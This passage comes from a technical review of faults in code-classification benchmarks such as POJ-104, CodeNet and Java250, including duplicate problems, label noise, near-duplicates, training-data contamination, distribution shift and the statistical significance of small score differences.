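Even when an edit leaves the evidence for a program's label intact, the score also depends on the data. Faults in a dataset can raise or lower clean accuracy. Faults that change the gap between clean accuracy and accuracy on edited programs are the most troublesome, because that gap is the usual measure of robustness.

### Identical problems, mixed languages and missing verdicts

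Puri and colleagues point out that some problems in POJ-104 are identical, such as numbers 26 and 62. A classifier can only guess between them. The test set has about 100 programs from each problem, so guessing misclassifies about half of the pair's 200 programs. Those 100 errors in 10,400 programs limit clean accuracy to about 99.0%. GraphCodeBERT's score of 98.68% corresponds to 137 errors. If most of them come from this pair, the model is nearly perfect on the other 102 problems.

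A second pair of identical problems would lower the accuracy limit to 98.1%, which GraphCodeBERT has already exceeded. Either there is no second pair, or the model distinguishes identical problems by something other than what the programs do, such as the habits of students from different years. If it correctly labels clearly more than half of the programs for problems 26 and 62, it must be using such a clue. Treating 26 and 62 as separate classes also makes classifiers look slightly less robust than they are, because a prediction that switches from 26 to 62 after an edit counts as an error. Merging the two classes would fix both issues.

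Because POJ-104 mixes C and C++, some researchers have left out programs their tools couldn't process. The excluded programs are probably less conventional, so accuracy on the rest is likely to be a little too high.

*Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality* (Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset as correct solutions in C, but the dataset has no verdicts or language labels to confirm this. An incorrect solution usually looks like an attempt at its exercise, so the missing verdicts should have little effect on clean accuracy. They matter more when researchers run the programs to check their edits. For example, an incorrect program may read a variable before setting it, and a harmless edit can then change its output. Gautam and colleagues avoid both problems in COFO by keeping only accepted programs and storing each language separately.

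Copies of a dataset can contain errors that the original does not. bstee615 reported in *NonMatchingSplitsSizesError from huggingface dataset for POJ-104* that a widely available copy of the retrieval version had 32,500 training programs and 8,500 validation programs instead of 32,000 and 8,000. With the 12,000 test programs, the total was 53,000, which is 1,000 more than POJ-104 contains, so some programs must have appeared twice. A maintainer has since fixed the copy, but earlier results may come from overlapping sets.

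### Wrong labels

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Label Learning for Program Understanding*, measured the effect of wrong labels by deliberately changing some of the training labels in Java250, which they treat as free of errors. In one version they replaced labels at random, and in the other they gave each chosen program the label of the next class in the list. The test labels stayed correct. The table shows accuracy in percent.

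| Model | No wrong labels | 10% random | 50% random | 40% moved to the next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 93.0 | 86.7 | 56.6 | 56.3 |
| Graph network (GIN) | 93.2 | 89.2 | 78.7 | 61.4 |
| CodeBERT | 98.1 | 97.6 | 96.1 | 85.6 |
| UniXcoder | 98.4 | 97.9 | 96.7 | 90.2 |

The pre-trained models, CodeBERT and UniXcoder, lost about two points when half of the training labels were random, while the LSTM lost 36. Wrong training labels therefore exaggerate the advantage of pre-trained models over small ones. Errors in the test labels lower every model's score, including that of a perfect model.

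High scores also limit how many random label errors a test set can contain. UniXcoder agreed with 98.39% of the 15,000 test labels. A classifier will almost never match a randomly wrong label, so at most about 1.6% of the labels can be wrong in this way. This limit doesn't apply to systematic errors, which a classifier can learn, or to failed solutions labeled with the problem they were meant to solve.

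### Near-duplicates

A classifier can label a near-copy of a training program from memory. Allamanis, in the duplication study mentioned earlier, expresses the effect of repeated files on a score as a weighted average:

```
reported score = (1 − d) × score on distinct files + d × score on extra copies
```

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 test files are extra copies, and a classifier is right on 85% of the distinct files and 99% of the extra copies. Its measured accuracy is 87.8%, but a user whose files include no extra copies would see 85%.

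Allamanis examined ten public collections of code and found that between 4.7% and 68.7% of the files or functions were duplicates, depending on the collection. POJ-104 was not one of the ten, but Puri and colleagues describe its share of near-duplicates as low compared with other datasets, without giving a figure. To measure how duplicates affect scores, Allamanis trained models on collections that included them, then tested the models with and without the test files that had copies in the training set.

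| Task | Score with copies (%) | Score without copies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next JavaScript token | 55.1 | 49.1 |
| The same, names only | 17.7 | 8.6 |
| Naming Java methods (F1) | 51.0 | 44.7 |
| Naming JavaScript variables | 55.0 | 34.4 |

The largest relative losses were in predicting names, which are hard to guess unless the model has seen the same file before. Problem classification only requires choosing from a fixed list, so duplicates probably inflate its scores less. But they may still affect which model scores highest. As Allamanis enlarged a language model, it benefited more from duplicates, apparently because a larger model can memorise more.

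Duplicates may also distort robustness scores. Editing a memorised program can stop the model from recognising it, so accuracy may fall further than it would on programs the model had to classify by their general features. Duplicates would then inflate accuracy on unedited programs more than on edited ones, making the classifier look more fragile than it is on new programs. Comparing the accuracy drop for test programs with and without a near-copy in the training set would show how large this effect is.

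CodeNet's benchmarks exclude near-duplicates, but the filter misses copies with enough renamed variables. Allamanis suggests giving each group of copies the same total weight as a single file when deleting them would waste useful data. He also recommends a simple baseline that looks up the most similar training programs. If it does surprisingly well, the test set probably contains copies of training programs. Whether a test should include copies depends on its purpose. Excluding them from a test of plagiarism detectors would leave out the most important cases.

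### Clues that happen to go with the label

An experiment by Damásio and colleagues shows how easily a classifier can learn the wrong thing. They tested whether a classifier could identify which of ten tools had transformed a program. The tools included compiler settings, O-LLVM's obfuscations and mixtures of source-level edits. For each tool, they used 400 transformed programs for training and 100 for testing, and they chose the programs in four ways.

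| Programs given to the tools | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same 500 solutions to one problem for every tool | About 25% |
| The same 500 programs for every tool, five from each of 100 problems | About 25% |
| Solutions to a different problem for each tool | High |
| Different programs for each tool, from the same mix of problems | About 25% |

Random guessing would score 10%. When each obfuscator was paired with its own programming problem, the classifier could get the right answer by recognising the problem, and Damásio and colleagues conclude that it did. The high score is therefore weak evidence that obfuscators leave recognisable traces, although it would have seemed convincing without the other three versions of the experiment.

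A classifier that should recognise problems can also rely on features that merely correlate with them. For example, some exercises in POJ-104 may attract more C++ solutions than others. CodeNet combines two online judges with different users and conventions, so a classifier that recognised the judge could rule out many problems.

The templates that some C++ contestants paste into every solution are a less obvious case. They may confuse classifiers, as mentioned earlier, but a template could also reveal the label if its owner had solved only a few of the benchmark's problems. Program length also provides some information, though the check by da Silva and colleagues showed that it can't explain the high scores on their data.

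Clues of this kind raise clean accuracy, but their effect on robustness scores depends on the edit. Renaming variables removes clues in the names, so a classifier that relies on them looks fragile. Renaming doesn't change the number of instructions, so a classifier that relies on program size looks robust to it, even if it has learned nothing about the algorithm. Inserting dead code would reveal that reliance. Researchers can test for a suspected clue by making it equally common in every class, as Damásio and colleagues did when they gave every tool the same programs. To test whether a classifier relies on the habits of individual contestants, they can put different people in the training and test sets.

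### New programmers, later programs and unusual code

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *CodeS*, built tests of this kind from Java250, Python800 and a new collection, Python75, which contains 200,462 accepted solutions to 75 AtCoder problems. Each classifier was tested on two sets with the same problems as its training set. The familiar set resembled the training programs, while the shifted set differed in one of four ways:

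- other people had written the programs
- contestants had submitted the programs later
- the programs used unusual tokens
- the programs had unusual syntax trees, as measured by their average distance from other solutions to the same problem

The table shows accuracy on the familiar set and then on the shifted set, in percent.

| Shift | Dataset | Token counts | Convolution over tokens | CodeBERT |
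|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Java250 | 72.4 → 71.6 | 85.9 → 82.8 | 96.3 → 96.3 |
| Programmers | Python800 | 67.3 → 63.4 | 77.2 → 66.9 | 96.2 → 97.0 |
| Time | Python75 | 92.4 → 88.1 | 97.5 → 92.6 | 98.1 → 99.4 |
| Tokens | Java250 | 76.3 → 35.3 | 89.0 → 65.9 | 96.9 → 89.3 |
| Tokens | Python75 | 94.1 → 45.3 | 97.5 → 61.0 | 98.5 → 96.9 |
| Syntax trees | Java250 | 76.0 → 50.9 | 86.7 → 75.9 | 97.4 → 88.6 |
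| Syntax trees | Python75 | 93.5 → 63.5 | 97.0 → 71.2 | 99.5 → 87.0 |
| Syntax trees | Python800 | 66.4 → 67.8 | 77.9 → 77.8 | 96.2 → 97.8 |

CodeBERT's scores hardly changed on programs by new programmers or from later dates, which suggests that its high scores don't come mainly from recognising individual contestants. In most cases, every model found unusual code harder. Part of that gap arises because Hu and colleagues moved the unusual programs into the shifted set, which also made the familiar set easier. On Java250, CodeBERT scored 95.7% on the familiar set after a random split and 96.9% after the researchers set aside programs with unusual tokens.

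*Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated these tests with five pre-trained models. On programs with unusual syntax trees, accuracy fell by 12.6 to 15.7 percentage points for Python75 but rose by 1.2 to 2.1 points for Python800. On programs by new programmers, it changed by at most about one point, and later programs were slightly easier than earlier ones. The agreement with the 2022 results is encouraging, but both studies used the same shifted sets, so they are not independent.

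Hu and colleagues report that GraphCodeBERT's accuracy on Python800 rose from 96.19% to 97.77% on programs with unusual tokens, whereas Shi and colleagues found that it fell by 8.15 points under the token shift. The 2022 table from Hu and colleagues also lists 96.19% and 97.77% as CodeBERT's result for unusual syntax trees, so one entry is probably a copy of the other.

Users could cope with such drops if the models could flag unfamiliar programs. Shi and colleagues tested nine methods for this, including the energy score. On the same syntax-tree shift that reduced accuracy by up to 15.7 points, every method had an AUC (the ranking measure explained earlier) below 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

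### Moving to another dataset or to new problems

Puri and colleagues trained the same retrieval model, MISIM, on GCJ-297 and on C++1000, then tested both versions on POJ-104 to see how well each dataset prepared the model for another. The version trained on GCJ-297 scored 10% higher in validation, which used held-out problems from its own dataset, but 12% lower on POJ-104. The higher validation score therefore did not indicate better performance on another dataset. The two validation sets contain different problems, so the one from GCJ-297 may have been easier.

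The reasons for the difference on POJ-104 are less certain. Puri and colleagues mention that CodeNet excludes duplicates, and that 20 problems account for half of the submissions in GCJ-297. The second reason is doubtful because each training step uses 16 randomly chosen problems with five solutions each. If every problem is equally likely to be chosen, one with 7,000 solutions has no more influence than one with 500. Two other possible reasons are that C++1000 has more than three times as many problems as GCJ-297, and that CodeNet's problems are mostly teaching exercises, like those in POJ-104. Training on equal numbers of problems and solutions from each source would help separate these explanations.

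A problem classifier has no label for an unfamiliar problem, so its accuracy on one is zero. Clone detection can test whether models learn anything that carries over to new problems. Kitsios and colleagues surveyed nine leading clone detectors and found that all had been tested on problems that also occurred in training. When they tested three such detectors on new problems, F1 fell by 31% on average and by up to 48%. For three general language models prompted with examples, it fell by only 3% on average. However, the best F1 scores on new problems were similar, at 71.5% for the trained detectors and 69% for the language models.

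Liu and colleagues trained detectors on one seventh of the problems in POJ-104, tested them on the rest and got weak results. They trained on only about 15 problems, which may partly explain the weak results. Retrieval scores already reflect performance on new problems, so they are a better guide to open-ended uses than clean accuracy.

### Short exercises and a closed list of answers

Most programs in CodeNet consist of a single function that reads input and prints a result. Puri and colleagues warn that the dataset is unsuitable for studying business software that has its own libraries and design patterns. An edit to such software may affect several files, and a classifier may have to work out what a function does without seeing the code that calls it. High accuracy on programming exercises like these is weak evidence that a classifier can do this.

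Ordinary software also isn't limited to a fixed set of 104 tasks. Kitsios and colleagues argue that most tasks in a large project will be missing from any training set. They cite a finding that blocks of code longer than seven lines are mostly unique, while the usual clone-detection datasets cover between 10 and 104 tasks. Tests like Bui's, which give a classifier credit for rejecting unfamiliar programs, are closer to this situation.

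Even within the list, the labels are only as reliable as the judge's tests. Suppose a student solves the sum exercise with Program A but declares `total` as a `short`, a type that usually holds numbers up to 32,767. The program is correct up to n = 255, where the sum is 32,640. For n = 256, the sum is 32,896, but on most computers the program prints −32,640. The exercise allows n up to 1,000, but if the judge's largest test is n = 100, the judge accepts the program. This hardly affects clean accuracy, because the program still looks like a solution to the sum exercise, but it means that two programs in the same class may not be equivalent, even on permitted inputs. Tests at the limits of the permitted range would catch many of these errors.

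### Programs that language models have already seen

Language models train on much of the internet, where solutions to well-known exercises are widespread. The Hugging Face page for one copy of POJ-104, *CodeXGLUE -- Clone Detection (POJ-104)*, has the entry "Contaminated: Very Likely". This is the judgement of whoever prepared the copy, not a measurement.

Direct evidence that benchmark samples appear in training data comes from other benchmarks. In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) compared 83 software benchmarks with the code used to train StarCoder, a language model whose training data is public. An automatic search flagged similar pairs, and eight experienced programmers checked them. On average, 4.8% of the samples in a Python benchmark were in the training data, compared with 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++. Some benchmarks were far above these averages, including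 the clone-detection dataset BigCloneBench at 55.7% and QuixBugs, a set of 40 faulty programs, at 100%. The search could miss heavily rewritten copies, so the true shares may be higher.

Models can do much better on benchmark problems that were in their training data. On APPS, a collection of programming problems, a version of StarCoder with 7 billion weights solved leaked problems at 4.9 times the rate of the others. Leaked problems may also be more popular or easier, so memorization may not explain the whole difference. The size of the leak is uncertain because Zhou and colleagues report that 108 samples, or 10.8%, leaked, but give the size of APPS as 10,000, which would make the share 1.1%.

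Having seen a program before fine-tuning helps a model less in problem classification than having seen the answer to a question helps in question answering. The label is an ID number that usually doesn't appear in the code, so the model still has to learn which number belongs to which problem. But it may already have learned which programs solve the same problem, for instance from online collections of solutions with the problem's name at the top of each file.

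Contamination can't explain all of the high scores. CodeBERT scored 98.51% on POJ-104, although the six languages in its pre-training didn't include C or C++. C-BERT, which trained on public C projects, scored 98.41%. Contamination is a greater concern for large language models, whose developers often keep their training data secret. Seeing the test programs during training raises a model's accuracy on unedited programs and, like near-duplicates, could make the drop after an edit look larger. The best remedy is to test a model on exercises and solutions that appeared after its training data was collected. CodeNet came out in 2021, so none of its programs meet this condition for a model from 2026.

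### When every model scores about 98%

A test set is a sample, and a different sample of programs would give a slightly different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of this variation. For an accuracy p measured on n programs, it is

```
standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )
               = √( 0.984 × 0.016 / 10,400 )
               = 0.0012, or 0.12 percentage points
```

The second line uses C-BERT's accuracy on POJ-104. About 95% of samples should give a score within two standard errors of the true value, so the true accuracy is probably between 98.2% and 98.7%. If two models are tested on separate sets of this size, their scores must differ by about 0.34 points, or 35 programs, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT differ by only 0.17 points, or about 18 programs.

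Two models can be compared more precisely when they are tested on the same programs, because only the programs that exactly one of them classifies correctly affect the difference in their scores. Suppose only GraphCodeBERT is right on 30 programs and only CodeBERT is right on 12. The difference is 18 programs, with a standard error of about √(30 + 12), or 6.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the numbers were 100 and 82, the difference would still be 18, but the standard error would be 13.5 and chance could easily explain it. Readers can do this calculation only if researchers publish every prediction.

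The standard error covers only the variation from the choice of test programs. Retraining a model also changes its score. Puri and colleagues report a variation of 0.01 points for C-BERT on POJ-104, but 0.66 points for one of their graph networks on Java250. Scores for the same model also differ between research groups. CodeBERT's accuracy on Java250 was 97.8% in *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* and 98.05% in the study by Wang and colleagues, where GraphCodeBERT led it by only 0.21 points.

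The calculation also assumes that the test programs are independent and that the problems stay the same. Near-duplicates reduce the effective number of programs. For claims about programming exercises in general, the sample size is the 104 problems rather than the 10,400 test programs, and those problems were not randomly selected from all exercises.

Most drops in accuracy after edits are much too large to be due to chance. The standard error is 0.49 points when accuracy is near 50%, while the six edits in the 2026 InvPT study lowered CodeBERT's accuracy on POJ-104 by more than 47 points. Differences between defences can be small enough to be due to chance. In the same study, InvPT raised GraphCodeBERT's accuracy on edited POJ-104 programs from 52.0% to 52.7%, which is about one standard error of the difference if we treat the two results as independent.

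### The case for exercise programs

Despite these faults, exercise programs make it easy to change one thing at a time. Damásio and colleagues used POJ-104 to vary the number of classes from 4 to 64 and found that accuracy fell only slowly as the number grew. A random forest trained on instruction counts was right about 80% of the time with 64 classes. Because every class had the same number of programs, accuracy and F1 gave the same information. Wang and colleagues could measure the effect of wrong labels only because they had a dataset with labels they trusted. Such experiments would be much harder with collections of real vulnerabilities, where experts have rejected about half of the labels they checked.

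Comparing a model's scores on original and edited programs also reduces the effect of some faults in the benchmarks. Both versions of a program have the same author, exercise, template and label. A wrong label stays wrong after the edit, so label errors lower both scores and usually have little effect on the difference between them. Researchers can also run programs on CodeNet's sample inputs to help catch edits that break them.

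This defence works less well for near-duplicates and contamination, since an edit can disrupt a model's memory of a program. It also doesn't show that the same edit would matter as much in ordinary software, where names carry more information and functions depend on one another. Researchers can use exercises to find out which edits cause errors and why, then repeat the most informative tests on code from real projects.
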